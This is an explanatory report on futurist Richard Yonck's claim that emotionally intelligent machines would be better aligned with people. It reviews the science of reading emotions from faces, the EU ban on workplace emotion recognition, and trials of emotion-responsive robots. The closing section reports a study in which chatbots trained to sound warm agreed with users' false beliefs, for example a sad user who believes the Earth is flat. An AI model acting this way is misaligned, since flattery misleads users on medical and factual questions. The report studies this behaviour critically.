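# Richard Yonck's argument that emotional intelligence could make AI better aligned with humans

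## What does Yonck argue, and where does he argue it?

Richard Yonck is an American futurist and science writer who trained in foresight at the University of Houston and advises businesses on technological change. In his book *Heart of the Machine* (2017), and in essays and interviews since, he argues that emotion will be central to how people and intelligent machines get along. He also argues that machines that can handle emotion will be more compatible with people.

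Affective computing is the branch of computer science that deals with detecting, responding to and simulating emotion. Examples include software that infers boredom from a face and a robot that makes its voice sound cheerful. Yonck calls the ability such machines would have "artificial emotional intelligence". In AI safety research, alignment means making an AI system pursue what people intend and value. This requires the system both to know what people want and to have a matching objective, meaning whatever its training or its builders have set it to bring about.

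Yonck writes for a general audience, mostly about products, robots and professions. His remarks on alignment are a few sentences spread over several years, so readers have to piece his argument together.

### Picard's weighting function

The central idea comes from Rosalind Picard, the electrical engineer who founded affective computing at the MIT Media Lab in the mid-1990s. Yonck retells how she got there in American Mensa's *Building Our Emotionally Intelligent Future*, an essay from shortly before the book came out in March 2017. (The online text has no byline, but its author interviewed Picard, and the notice at the foot advertises Yonck's book.)

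Picard had worked on many kinds of AI system, and they kept failing when conditions went beyond what their designers expected. She concluded that the systems could not adjust how much importance they gave to things from moment to moment. A person crossing a road does this without deciding to, noticing the lorry and ignoring the shop windows. Picard went to cognitive scientists, psychologists and vision researchers to find out how brains manage it, and kept finding that emotion was involved in directing attention, assigning value, and forming and retrieving memories.

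Picard did not welcome the discovery. Her field relied on mathematics and circuits, and Yonck writes that moving into something as "irrational" as emotion could have ended her career. Picard has said the same on the Association for Computing Machinery's podcast, ACM ByteCast: "I thought emotion would ruin my career." She went ahead anyway, writing an internal MIT paper called "Affective Computing" and then a book of the same name, and later led a research group on the subject.

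Yonck's whole argument starts from something Picard told him. She said that computers had no feelings about anything mattering, and that if they were going to help people they would need "this weighting function that tells them some things matter more than others". In engineering, a weighting function is a rule that gives each input or outcome a number according to how much it should count. A machine can use one without feeling anything, but somebody has to decide whose priorities the numbers represent. Picard said computers need the weights because "certain bits matter more to us than others". The words "to us", meaning people, are the important ones for alignment, but Yonck tends to drop them when he restates the idea in later years.

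Yonck also cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio, whose somatic marker hypothesis dates from the same period. Damasio proposed that bodily feelings associated with past outcomes mark options as good or bad before a person reasons about them, so someone who loses those feelings may make bad decisions even when they reason well.

### The book

Yonck's working title for *Heart of the Machine* was *Emotional Machines: When Computers Know What You Feel*, according to Scientific American's *Richard Yonck* profile. The finished book has eighteen chapters in three parts, which are titled "The Road to Affective Computing", "The Rise of Emotional Machines" and "The Future of Artificial Emotional Intelligence" in the contents list on Schweitzer Online's *Heart of the Machine* page. Part one goes from stone tools to the first sociable robots. Part two surveys uses, including teaching, war and care. Part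 three covers love, family life and fiction, and ends with chapters called "For Better and For Worse" and "Will AIs Dream of Electric Sheep?". Many chapters open with a short invented scene, such as a father forbidding his daughter to marry a robot.

Library Journal reviewed *Heart of the Machine* favourably and found it strongest on past and present developments. The book's claims relevant to alignment, however, concern machines that nobody had built in 2017.

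### The argument in four steps

The numbered steps below reconstruct Yonck's argument. Each step comes from him or his reviewers, but the order and numbering are this report's, because he does not lay the argument out as a chain.

1. Emotion is an early and basic form of human communication. Kurzweil (2017), in *How we'll end up merging with our technology*, his New York Times review of the book, summarises the evidence from prehistory. Early hominids handed down the skill of making stone tools for over three million years, for most of that time without language, and Yonck holds that emotional expression did the work of teaching. Yonck, in *Future Reflections on the Developing Emotion Economy*, a guest post for the emotion-recognition company Affectiva, puts it more broadly: emotion sits "as a foundation beneath all human communication".

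2. Emotion assigns value and guides attention, which makes it part of intelligence. This is Picard's finding turned into a general thesis, and here Yonck's own words are on record. In Hawkins (2022), in *The Rise and Rise of Homo Tempus*, an interview for the magazine CounterPunch, he rejects the old science-fiction contrast of emotion and logic and calls emotion "as much part of our intelligence as our ability to reason logically". An advanced AI may therefore need its own way of assigning value in response to past, present and expected future conditions. It would have to work quite differently from the human one, he adds, since an AI has no hormones and no body.

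3. Machines that read and reflect emotion will work with people on human terms. In the Mensa essay Yonck presents this as the next stage in a long development of interfaces. People do not want to deal with computers on the computers' terms, so designers moved to touch, gesture and voice, and emotion comes next. The book has homelier examples, which readers have copied out on Goodreads' *Heart of the Machine Quotes* page: a car that warns a driver whose alertness is dropping, teaching software that changes the lesson when a pupil gets frustrated, a counselling program that learns what sets off someone's anger.

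4. Merging with superintelligent AI is the best route to a good outcome, and it requires technology that understands emotion. This step rests on Kurzweil. He writes that Yonck "argues, same as I have", that merging is the best strategy for ensuring a beneficial outcome, and then that achieving it requires technology able to understand and master human emotion.

Some of these steps are better supported than others. For step 1, the book also repeats the psychologist Albert Mehrabian's well-known figures, that words carry 7 per cent of communication, tone of voice 38 per cent and nonverbal behaviour 55 per cent. Mehrabian's experiments tested how listeners judge a speaker's liking or disliking when words, tone and facial expression conflict, so his percentages do not apply to communication in general. Step 1 does not need them, because few people would deny that infants signal by emotion before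 they can speak and that animals do so without speech.

For step 3, Yonck says in the Mensa essay that numerous studies show benefits when people deal with systems that are aware of emotion and reflect it. The study he singles out compared pupils taught by a physically present robot with pupils who had a software voice, an on-screen avatar or no tutor, and the robot's pupils scored best. This result concerns the tutor's physical presence and does not isolate the effect of emotion, so a robot with no emotional abilities might have done as well.

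Step 4 has the least support in Yonck's own words, though other readers found something like it in the book. In a review of his next book, Library Journal reported that in *Heart of the Machine* he wanted humans to plan on "mutualistic symbiosis" with some form of AI. The philosopher Gareth Southwell, in a Goodreads review of *Heart of the Machine*, found him keen on "homo hybridus", a blend of human and machine that Yonck treats as almost inevitable. Yonck himself calls the bond between early humans and their tools "one of the most successful symbiotic relationships this planet has ever seen". So he plainly expects a merger and likes the idea. The evidence that he considers it the best strategy for safety, with emotional understanding as a condition, comes from Kurzweil's two sentences. Kurzweil does not make clear whether the condition is Yonck's or his own gloss.

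### Where human values come in

Two short passages by Yonck matter most on the link between emotion and a machine's values. One is an extract from his book on Goodreads, where he calls emotions "critical in making machine intelligence more compatible with our own" and says this will be essential for healthier interactions in a "hopefully shared future". He means "hopefully" seriously, since in another extract he allows that accelerating progress could end with machine intelligence "as the sole survivor".

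In the other passage, from the 2022 interview, Yonck does use the language of alignment. Hawkins had asked why anyone should want emotional machines, when the usual point of a machine is that it is logical and precise. Yonck replied that every other kind of mind differs from the human one because it starts from a different point. He added that as AI becomes more capable of understanding the world, "we'll need it to better align with human values". He then immediately turned to emotion, discussing how people assign value and direct their attention, and how this goes awry without emotion.

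Taken literally, Yonck's answer is about capability. He suggests that an ability to assign value may be crucial to "one day developing an advanced AI", but he does not say that emotion would align a machine. Only the order of his sentences connects the suggestion to human values. He also uses "value" in two senses. To assign value is to rank things by importance, while human values are the particular things people care about, and a machine might rank decisively by a standard that no person shares. Picard's "to us" would have tied the ranking to human values, at least on paper.

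Yonck's argument that emotion could lead to a good outcome has two versions, and a reader could accept either and reject the other. In the 2022 interview, the machine needs something like emotion of its own, meaning a working system of priorities. In the version Kurzweil reports, the machine needs to understand human emotion well enough for people to merge with it. The machine's own priorities hardly come up there, presumably because a merger would leave no separate machine to align.

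### His qualifications

In the Mensa essay, Yonck writes that a device with some emotional awareness does not necessarily experience feelings, and that it might need higher levels of consciousness to do so. He thinks emotion, or some analogue of it, could prove critical to reaching those levels, as he believes it was in human evolution, but he calls the whole subject highly speculative. By Southwell's account, the closing chapters hold that machines that truly feel are very unlikely, and that machines that convincingly simulate human thought and behaviour are much less unlikely. Since nobody could tell the two apart from outside, Yonck leans towards the view that such machines should have rights as a precaution. Southwell considers this an argument from ignorance.

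Yonck also points out that a system that can read a person's feelings can change them. In the Mensa essay, he warns of automated threats to privacy, financial security, autonomy and free will, and the publisher's summary of the book mentions surveillance and "mass control". He raises these concerns early, "while we still have time to influence" how things turn out, according to a press comment quoting him on Mohrbooks Literary Agency's *Heart of the Machine* page.

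Yonck's emphasis varies with where he publishes. In his post for Affectiva, he treats privacy mainly as an issue that might turn public opinion and lead to "regulation overreach". The company's chief executive, Rana el Kaliouby, later wrote the foreword to the paperback. Even so, Yonck used the post to warn Affectiva's readers that inflated expectations could lead investors to withdraw, causing an "emotion AI winter". He also urged the industry to set standards early, arguing that the internet's architects had assumed a level of trust that did not survive commercial growth. He closed with the hope that emotionally aware machines might one day help people overcome the cognitive biases their emotions cause. This seems at odds with step 2. If people rely on emotion to know what matters, but it also regularly misleads them about it, a machine modelled on human emotion would have to reproduce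 the guidance without the errors, and Yonck does not explain how.

On the risk of machines acting against people, he told Hawkins that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) could differ from earlier dangerous inventions because it might make precautions useless. He cited Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark, two prominent writers on the risks of advanced AI, and granted that the problem may prove "very thorny". For now, he sees "far more to fear from how some people will misuse AI". He also thinks that someone will build any technology whose time has come, so the sensible course is to be early and put in safeguards. Emotional intelligence is one safeguard an early developer might build in, though by his account not the only one.

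### What he has said since

*Future Minds*, his second book on AI, follows intelligence from the Big Bang to the end of the universe. *Library Journal*'s reviewer describes a future in which people work alongside "inscrutably complex, benign" artificial intelligences to draw energy from quasars and black holes. The reviewer also complains that Yonck does not properly address the chance that AI will worsen the social problems of its designers' world. An argument about alignment needs to explain why these intelligences would be benign.

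Yonck was still discussing emotion in 2025, when he appeared on the podcast Crazy Wisdom. According to the show notes, which are the producers' summary and not his own words, he described emotions as signals of what matters that help to set priorities, and said that building this understanding into AI could produce systems that collaborate better with people. He also described the relationship between humans and machines as an evolving partnership in which neither dominates, according to the notes.

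In a much longer 2026 interview, *The Mind at the End of the Universe with Richard Yonck* (Fisher), he took a different approach. He called large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots, "a dead end eventually" on the way to superintelligence. He said they statistically reflect what people have put on the web, whereas humans learn from birth by moving through a physical world and dealing with other people. He expected progress to come from other methods and spoke with respect of Yann LeCun, the AI pioneer who had left Meta to found a company along those lines. Language models have kept improving quickly since then, which makes "dead end" harder to defend but does not refute a forecast about where they will finally stop. Today's chatbots can provide evidence on step 3 of his argument, about how people fare with responsive machines, but Yonck could reply that they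 do not bear on step 2 because they are not the kind of AI he had in mind.

He also objects to the phrase "artificial general intelligence". He told Fisher that human intelligence is not general but suited to one ecological niche, as a bat's or a dolphin's is to another, and that a machine's will be different again. He has become, if anything, more doubtful about machine consciousness than he was in the book. He has written an academic paper on whether an AI could achieve personhood, and he keeps returning to the problem that nobody can prove whether a machine is conscious. People attribute minds to things far too easily, as they did with ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot that users talked to as though it were a person. But if a machine did become conscious, he asks, "are we creating our overlords or are we creating slaves?"

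For the coming decades he prefers what he calls hybrid intelligence, in which AI does the laborious, repetitive and very fast work, and people contribute intuition, creativity and the ability to relate to others, which he lists among the things "that AI doesn't do well". In 2017 he expected machines to acquire the ability to relate to people soon, but by 2026 he was assigning that role to humans, at least for the near term.

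### How reviewers received it

Kurzweil's New York Times review is the most prominent endorsement of Yonck's argument, but it is not independent. Kurzweil had long advocated merging with AI himself, as he says in the review. One Goodreads reader complained that the newspaper should have told its readers that the book praises Kurzweil. The review is good evidence of what Yonck concluded, but little evidence that he is right.

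The least friendly review of *Heart of the Machine* is by the neurologist Richard Cytowic in the New York Journal of Books. He asks why anyone listens to futurists, given their record. His main charge is that Yonck keeps presenting decades-old research as new. On page one, Yonck calls affective computing a "relatively new" branch of AI, twenty years after Picard's book, and Cytowic finds the references to Damasio's 1994 work equally odd. The charge is fair as a comment on the book's journalism, but it does little to weaken the argument, since a finding from 1994 can be as true as one from 2017. Cytowic also calls it absurd of Yonck to write that people still struggle to define emotion, but Yonck has the stronger case here, because emotion researchers do disagree about what emotion is.

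Cytowic does not discuss alignment, so his review neither supports nor weakens steps 3 and 4. Yonck presents computers that recognise and respond to emotions as the next great step. Cytowic is more confident than Yonck about this technology, and objects that both abilities are "old hat".

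## Can machines tell what people feel?

Cytowic and Yonck both assume that emotion recognition works, and Yonck's argument depends on that assumption. A car that mistakes concentration for anger, or teaching software that mistakes a pupil's boredom for contentment, does not deal with people on human terms, even if it responds politely.

### Learning from labels

Emotion recognition means inferring what a person feels from signals such as their face, voice, skin or choice of words. To build most emotion recognition systems, engineers collect recordings, such as photographs of faces, and have people label each one, for example as "happy" or "angry". They then train a model by adjusting its internal settings so that its output matches the labels as often as possible. Its accuracy is the share of labels it matches when tested on pictures that were not used in training.

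Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings* describes a commercial example from an event in Liverpool, where 24 cameras recorded the small muscle movements in visitors' faces at five to ten frames per second. Software from the Texas company Zenus scored them for "happiness" and "engagement". Zenus had trained the software on a very large set of labelled facial expressions, and its chief executive was delighted with the accuracy.

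Labels of this kind usually record what an onlooker thought the person felt. If the labellers take a grimace of effort for anger, the program will learn to do the same, and its mistake will count as correct in testing. More data will make the program agree better with the labellers. Anyone who shares Yonck's optimism will hope that it also brings the program closer to what the person felt, but it does so only so far as the labellers were right.

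Some researchers ask people to make faces on request and label each image by the cue they gave, rather than relying on onlookers. According to Vice, a team at Ohio State University trained a program in 2014 on more than 5,000 images of 230 volunteers responding to cues such as "you smell a bad odor". The volunteers showed what they thought disgust looks like and did not need to feel it.

The best evidence for Yonck's argument comes from an experiment that used videos of faces in real pain and faces pretending to be in pain. People told the two apart about 52% of the time, close to guessing, while a computer system managed about 85%, according to Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *Computers are learning to read human emotions* (2014). So a machine can pick up information in a face that people miss. But the task offered only two options, and the researchers could check the answers because they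 could create the pain themselves. It would be hard to do the same for grief or resentment in daily life.

### Ekman's basic emotions

The labels would matter less if faces showed feelings in a way that everyone could read, which is roughly what the American psychologist Paul Ekman proposed. From the 1960s he argued that at least six emotions (happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise) are universal, and that people everywhere show them with the same facial movements. The New Yorker wrote that Affectiva, the company that published Yonck's guest post, relies on Ekman's work "like every company in this field".

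In one of his studies, Ekman read short stories to members of the Fore people of Papua New Guinea and asked them to show how their faces would look if they were in each story. He then showed videos of nine of them to 34 American students, who chose from six emotion words. The students picked the intended word 73% of the time for happiness, 68% for sadness, 51% for anger and 46% for disgust. They picked it 27% of the time for surprise and 18% for fear, about what guessing would produce.

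Ekman also helped create the Facial Action Coding System, which breaks any expression into numbered muscle movements called action units. Raising the inner brow is unit 1 and lowering the brow is unit 4. The system describes only movements, not feelings. The theory of basic emotions links the two. According to the theory, for instance, units 4, 5, 7 and 23 together express anger. Software built on the theory can therefore misidentify the movements or infer the wrong emotion from them.

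Ekman's followers assume that an emotion can be identified from its typical face, such as a scowl for anger. They expect some variation around that face and explain larger departures by social habits, such as hiding one's anger from the boss. Campolo argues in *Labels and Emotions* that this assumption made the psychology of expression an easy fit for machine learning, because both fields worked with pictures of faces and a short list of labels.

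### The 2019 review

In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) asked whether the evidence supports reading emotions from faces in this way. The five scientists reviewed more than 1,000 published findings on Ekman's six emotions, according to the Waisman Center (2019). One of the five was Aleix Martinez, whose laboratory at Ohio State had built the program trained on posed faces. Two others, Ralph Adolphs and Seth Pollak, had assumed in earlier papers that emotions can be read this way, and the group acknowledges this in the article.

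They applied three main tests. Reliability is how often people make the expected face when they feel an emotion. Specificity is whether they make that face only when they feel that emotion. Generalizability is whether the pattern holds across situations and cultures. For reliability, they used an existing scale on which 70% or more counts as strong evidence, 20 to 40% as weak, and anything below 20% as no support.

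To assess reliability, the review drew on a pooled analysis of 131 results from 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the predicted face in 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11 to 35% depending on the emotion. The correlation between the strength of the emotion and that of the expression was .31, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This is better than chance, but most of the time people did not make the predicted face.

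Specificity is largely unknown, because most studies did not report how often the face appeared without the emotion. The cases researchers have examined are not encouraging. People can produce a Duchenne smile at will, even though this smile, which wrinkles the corners of the eyes, is supposed to be the sign of real happiness. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 smiled this way. Interacting with the audience predicted the smile better than the winners' reported happiness did.

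Barrett and colleagues found no studies that measured spontaneous expressions during emotional events in small, remote societies. But some studies have examined how people in such places interpret faces. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea interpret the wide-eyed, gasping face that Ekman's theory assigns to fear as a threat.

The training labels depend on agreement among onlookers, which itself depends partly on how they are asked. People agree well when they choose from a short list of emotion words and much less when they can answer freely. Given other options, many call a scowling face "determined" or "puzzled". A program that sorts faces into a fixed set of emotions uses the same kind of short list, so the inflated agreement also raises its accuracy score.

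The review also covers how well software detects facial movements, known as action units. Software agreed with expert coders more than 90% of the time on laboratory pictures with good light and a face seen from the front. When 38 algorithms trained on a million images were tested on everyday pictures, accuracy fell below 83%. Emotion Researcher's *Emotion Recognition ≠ Emotion Understanding* describes a case in which the software picked out Abraham Lincoln's face in the background instead of the person sitting in front. Engineers can fix problems like these, and have no doubt fixed many since 2019, but better cameras will not strengthen the weak link between people's faces and their feelings.

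Signals from inside the body have not proved a reliable guide to emotion either, at least so far. When people are angry, their skin's electrical conductance can rise, fall or stay the same. Since no physical measurement identifies an emotion, scientists usually have to ask people what they feel, and some people cannot say. "Accuracy" in this field always means agreement with someone's judgement, which may be the person's own.

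Barrett and colleagues conclude that the meaning of a facial expression depends heavily on context. In *Context Reconsidered*, Barrett gives the example of a close-up of Serena Williams. Its emotional meaning changes completely once the viewer learns that she is triumphant, having just beaten her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open.

### The case for regularity

Other researchers think this picture is too bleak. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021) used machine learning on six million public videos from 144 countries to see which expressions appeared in which settings, such as weddings or sporting competitions. Each of the 16 expressions had its own pattern of settings, and these patterns were 70% the same across 12 regions of the world. They would not be this similar if people made expressions at random or if every culture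 used them in its own way.

The study is strong evidence for regularity, but it did not measure what anyone in the videos felt. ZME Science reported that English-speaking raters in India supplied the labels from which the network first learned to recognise the 16 expressions. Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024) partly addressed the concern about narrow labels in *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*. They had 5,833 people in six countries imitate expressions from photographs and rate them, in their own languages, for 48 emotions and mental states. The model identified 28 distinct dimensions of meaning, far more than Ekman's six. But the study measured what people take faces to mean, and many of its authors work for Hume AI, a company in the field. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* addresses feelings more directly.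 This experiment in North America, Europe and Japan used 45,231 videos of people's reactions and linked 12 dimensions of facial expression to differences in what the people themselves experienced.

Researchers also disagree about what the reliability figures show. The pooled analysis that Barrett and colleagues cited was by two Spanish psychologists, Durán and Fernández-Dols, who later published a fuller version, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021). It reported an average co-occurrence of .13 for complete expressions and .23 when partial ones were counted, with a correlation of .30, and concluded that the six emotions do not reliably produce their predicted faces. In *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), Witkower, Rule and Tracy drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. They pointed out that the association is up to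 one and a half times the size of the average effect in social psychology, and argued that it would have been larger if Durán and Fernández-Dols had not left out some relevant studies.

Both sides can be right because they are answering different questions. A correlation of .30 is respectable for a psychologist studying whether emotion influences the face at all, but low for a machine that has to identify what one person is feeling at one moment.

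### Scowls and anger: an illustration

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the people in a building are angry. Of the angry people, 30% scowl, and 5% of the others scowl too, because they are concentrating or have the sun in their eyes. A program detects every scowl without error and reports anger each time.

Out of 1,000 people, 100 are angry and 30 of those scowl. Of the 900 who are not angry, 45 scowl. The program therefore reports anger 75 times and is right 30 times:

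P(angry | scowl) = (0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.40

It is right in 40% of its reports of anger, and it misses 70 of the 100 angry people. It still classifies 885 of the 1,000 people correctly, or 88.5%, but a program that never reported anger would score 90%.

Barrett and colleagues call the step from face to feeling a reverse inference. Most experiments start with an emotion and look for the face, while a machine has to infer the emotion from the face. That inference also depends on how common the emotion is and how often the face appears without it. In the example, angry people are six times as likely to scowl as other people, so a scowl raises the probability of anger from 10% to 40%. This strong association is useful, but a machine that reported anger whenever it detected a scowl would still be wrong 60% of the time.

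The program already detects scowls perfectly, so more pictures of them would not help, but information about the situation would. If the 1,000 people had just heard that their flight was cancelled and half of them were angry, 86% of the program's reports of anger would be right, although it would still miss 70% of the angry passengers. Some feelings have no typical facial expression to detect. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* lists jealousy, envy, regret and schadenfreude among the likely examples.

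### What language models change

Large language models supply much of the missing context. They work from accounts of what happened and from what people write about themselves, and they were trained on an enormous amount of text about how people feel in different situations. In the pilot study *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions*, ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard each scored 97 on a test of emotional awareness, compared with French population averages of 56 for men and 59 for women.

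Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) ran a broader comparison in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*. In December 2024 and January 2025, they gave five published tests to six models: ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people, mostly students, who took the tests in the original validation studies.

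| Test | Task | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding | Choose what a character most likely feels, or what caused a feeling | 78% | 60% |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test (Blends) | Name the two emotions in a longer story | 85% | 67% |
| Situational Test of Emotion Management | Choose the most effective action for someone in a bad situation | 78% | 52% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, regulation | Choose helpful thoughts when upset at work | 86% | 56% |
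| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, management | Choose how to deal with another person's emotion at work | 75% | 45% |

Schlegel and colleagues then had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests and gave old and new versions to 467 people. Overall the two were equally difficult, although the new version of one test was far too easy. Raters judged that 88% of the new scenarios did not closely resemble any original one, so the model did more than reword the originals. Memory may still account for part of the high scores, since the questions from some of these tests are online. But the models did best on the regulation test, whose questions are under copyright. All six models are now old, and newer ones would probably do at least as well.

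These results fit Yonck's expectations from 2017 better than his doubts from 2026. Schlegel and colleagues describe what the models showed as cognitive empathy, meaning knowledge of what another person feels. They leave open whether a machine could be moved by those feelings.

A test with agreed answers has limits, though. In one question, Alfonso's unpleasant supervisor leaves the company, and the test-taker must choose whether he is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The correct answer is relief, which the test's designers derived from a theory about which situations cause which emotions. For other tests, the answers came from experts or a theory of conflict management. A high score therefore shows that a model's answers match psychologists' views of the typical person. A real person in Alfonso's position might worry about who comes next, or might miss the supervisor.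 The question also contains everything needed to answer it, whereas real people may leave out the important part, lie, or not know what they feel.

Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They note that real conversations are ambiguous, that small changes of wording can mislead a model, and that the tests come from Australia and Switzerland and may not suit other cultures. To find out whether a model can tell what a particular person feels, researchers would have to compare its guesses with that person's own reports on many occasions, including some when the person is hiding something.

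### The European ban

Doubts about the science have helped make some emotion recognition illegal in the European Union. Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act forbids companies to market or use AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act Spotlight on Emotional Recognition Systems in the Workplace* (2025), and the European Commission published guidelines two days later. The Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include the ban, according to Global Workplace Law and Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025).

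Recital 44 in the Act's preamble explains the ban by citing limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, the three shortcomings Barrett and colleagues had identified. It also cites the imbalance of power at work and in education, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* considers this the main reason. The law's structure supports this view, since a shop may still use emotion recognition on its customers, under the stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, even though shoppers' faces are no easier to read than employees'. The objection about power would remain even if the technology became accurate.

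Under the EU guidelines, software may detect that an employee is smiling but may not infer that the employee is happy, according to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*. A call centre may not track its workers' anger through webcams and voice analysis, and an employer may not use such tools in recruitment, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*. The medical exception does not cover general monitoring for stress or burnout, and the safety exception covers life and health but not theft or fraud. Pain and fatigue do not count as emotions, so the ban does not apply to Yonck's car that detects a tired driver. His teaching software, however, would be illegal in a European school if it inferred a pupil's frustration from the face or voice.

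It could read the same frustration from what the pupil types without breaking this article. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour, such as facial images. Inferring emotions from written text, the method at which language models are best, is outside its scope, according to the guidelines.

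## Are people safer with machines that respond to their emotions?

Step 3 of Yonck's argument depends on the assumption that a machine that can tell from someone's face or typed words that they are confused or upset will respond roughly as a considerate person would, by slowing down, explaining again, or calling for help. But a machine can recognise the feeling correctly and still respond badly, as when a chatbot notices that a user is sad and agrees with something false to cheer them up.

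### Measured benefits

The result closest to everyday safety comes from a driving simulator. In *Improving automotive safety by pairing driver emotion and car voice emotion* (2005), 40 people watched video clips that made them either happy or upset. They then drove for 20 minutes while a voice in the car asked questions and made small talk in either an energetic or a subdued tone. Drivers whose car voice matched their mood had, on average, fewer than half as many accidents as those with a mismatched voice. The effect is large for a change of tone, but the sample was small, with 40 drivers in four groups. The car also did not have to detect the drivers' moods, because the researchers had induced them. A real car that misread its driver's mood would choose the mismatched voice, which was associated with more accidents.

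Yonck's own example was a robot tutor. He does not name the study, but the closest match is *The Physical Presence of a Robot Tutor Increases Cognitive Learning Gains* (2012), in which Leyzberg, Spaulding and colleagues timed 100 adults, mostly Yale students, on four logic puzzles. People who got tips from a robot solved the last puzzle in 7.6 minutes on average, compared with 8.7 for those who got tips from a video of the robot, 9.1 for those who heard only its voice and 11.6 for those who got no tips. The program chose tips based on its estimate of which skills a person lacked, and took no account of feelings. Another group got tips from the same robot in random order and took 10.3 minutes, longer than the people who heard well-chosen tips from the voice alone. So the choice of tips seems to have mattered at least as much as the robot's physical presence.

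Two later experiments from MIT did use robots that responded to children's feelings. In the first, by Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues, in *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills*, a furry robot the size of a teddy bear played a Spanish vocabulary game with preschool children for two months. A phone beside it ran face-reading software from Affectiva. The software scored valence, meaning how positive the child's face looked, from −100 to 100, and engagement from 0 to 100. The robot tried out responses such as cheering, yawning or doing nothing, and learned which ones earned the highest reward with each child:

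reward = 0.4 × (valence + 100)/2 + 0.6 × engagement

The final comparison covered 18 of the 34 children. Between the first and last sessions, valence rose by 7 points among the nine children whose robot adapted to them, and fell by 18 among the nine whose robot kept its starting rules. Those starting rules already mirrored the child's mood, so the experiment compared two robots that responded to emotion and provides little evidence about a robot that doesn't.

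A bigger problem is that the reward includes no measure of how much Spanish the child learns. A robot could score well with a child who looked delighted but learned nothing, and Gordon and colleagues did not compare how many words the two groups learned. They also judged the children's mood with the same software that supplied the reward, so the robot may partly have learned to elicit facial expressions that the software scored highly.

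In *A Model-Free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization*, Park, Grover and colleagues (2019) compared learning among 67 children aged four to six who were bilingual or learning English. Over three months in schools, a robot swapped stories with some of the children, choosing stories to suit each child's engagement and language level. These children learned and retained more of the target words than children whose robot followed a fixed curriculum or who had no robot. This is good support for the teaching software Yonck imagined. It does not show how much of the gain came from responding to emotion, because the fixed-curriculum robot ignored language level too.

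*Loving AI* (Goertzel, Mossbridge and colleagues, 2017) describes a more ambitious project to have Sophia, a humanoid robot made by Hanson Robotics, express unconditional love and guide people through meditation. In a pilot in Hong Kong, the ten participants reported more loving feelings afterwards and their heart rates fell. The team called the results "preliminary and inconclusive" because the pilot was small and had no matched controls. People might well feel calmer after meditating for a quarter of an hour without a robot. One man described a transcendent experience after sitting with his eyes closed for about eight minutes because the software had stalled.

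Mossbridge, Mayet and colleagues reported two larger trials in *Emotionally-Sensitive AI-driven Android Interactions Improve Social Welfare*. In the first, with 26 people, the robot Sophia copied facial movements but did not try to identify emotions. The second, with 35 people, added an emotion recognition program that had matched 63% of the labels in testing. Loving feelings rose in both trials, but mood became significantly more pleasant only in the one without emotion recognition. The trials also differed in length and setting, so this hardly counts against the technology, but it gives no sign that recognising emotions added anything. Neither trial had an untreated group for comparison.

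### What happens when a chatbot becomes warmer

Most of these machines gave little advice that could be wrong, but chatbots give advice constantly. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested how that advice changes when a model becomes friendlier. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when this makes its answers less accurate or harms their interests.

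The three Oxford researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They told GPT-4o to rewrite each of the 3,667 replies to sound warmer without changing the meaning or the facts. They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o.

Next they asked the original and warm models the same questions. There were 500 each on general knowledge, common falsehoods and medicine, and 125 on conspiracy theories and disinformation. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. The warm models' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points in medicine, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase was 7.4 points, though the article's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points.

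The researchers also added sentences to the questions, such as a remark about the user's mood or a mistaken belief. The figures below come from separate calculations, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| An emotion (happiness, sadness or anger) | 8.9 |
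| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief about the answer | 11 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In the researchers' example, a user writes that they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and agrees. The gap between the two models widened most when users expressed sadness, while anger and happiness made no clear difference. This is awkward for Yonck's argument because sad users are among the people an emotionally intelligent machine is supposed to help.

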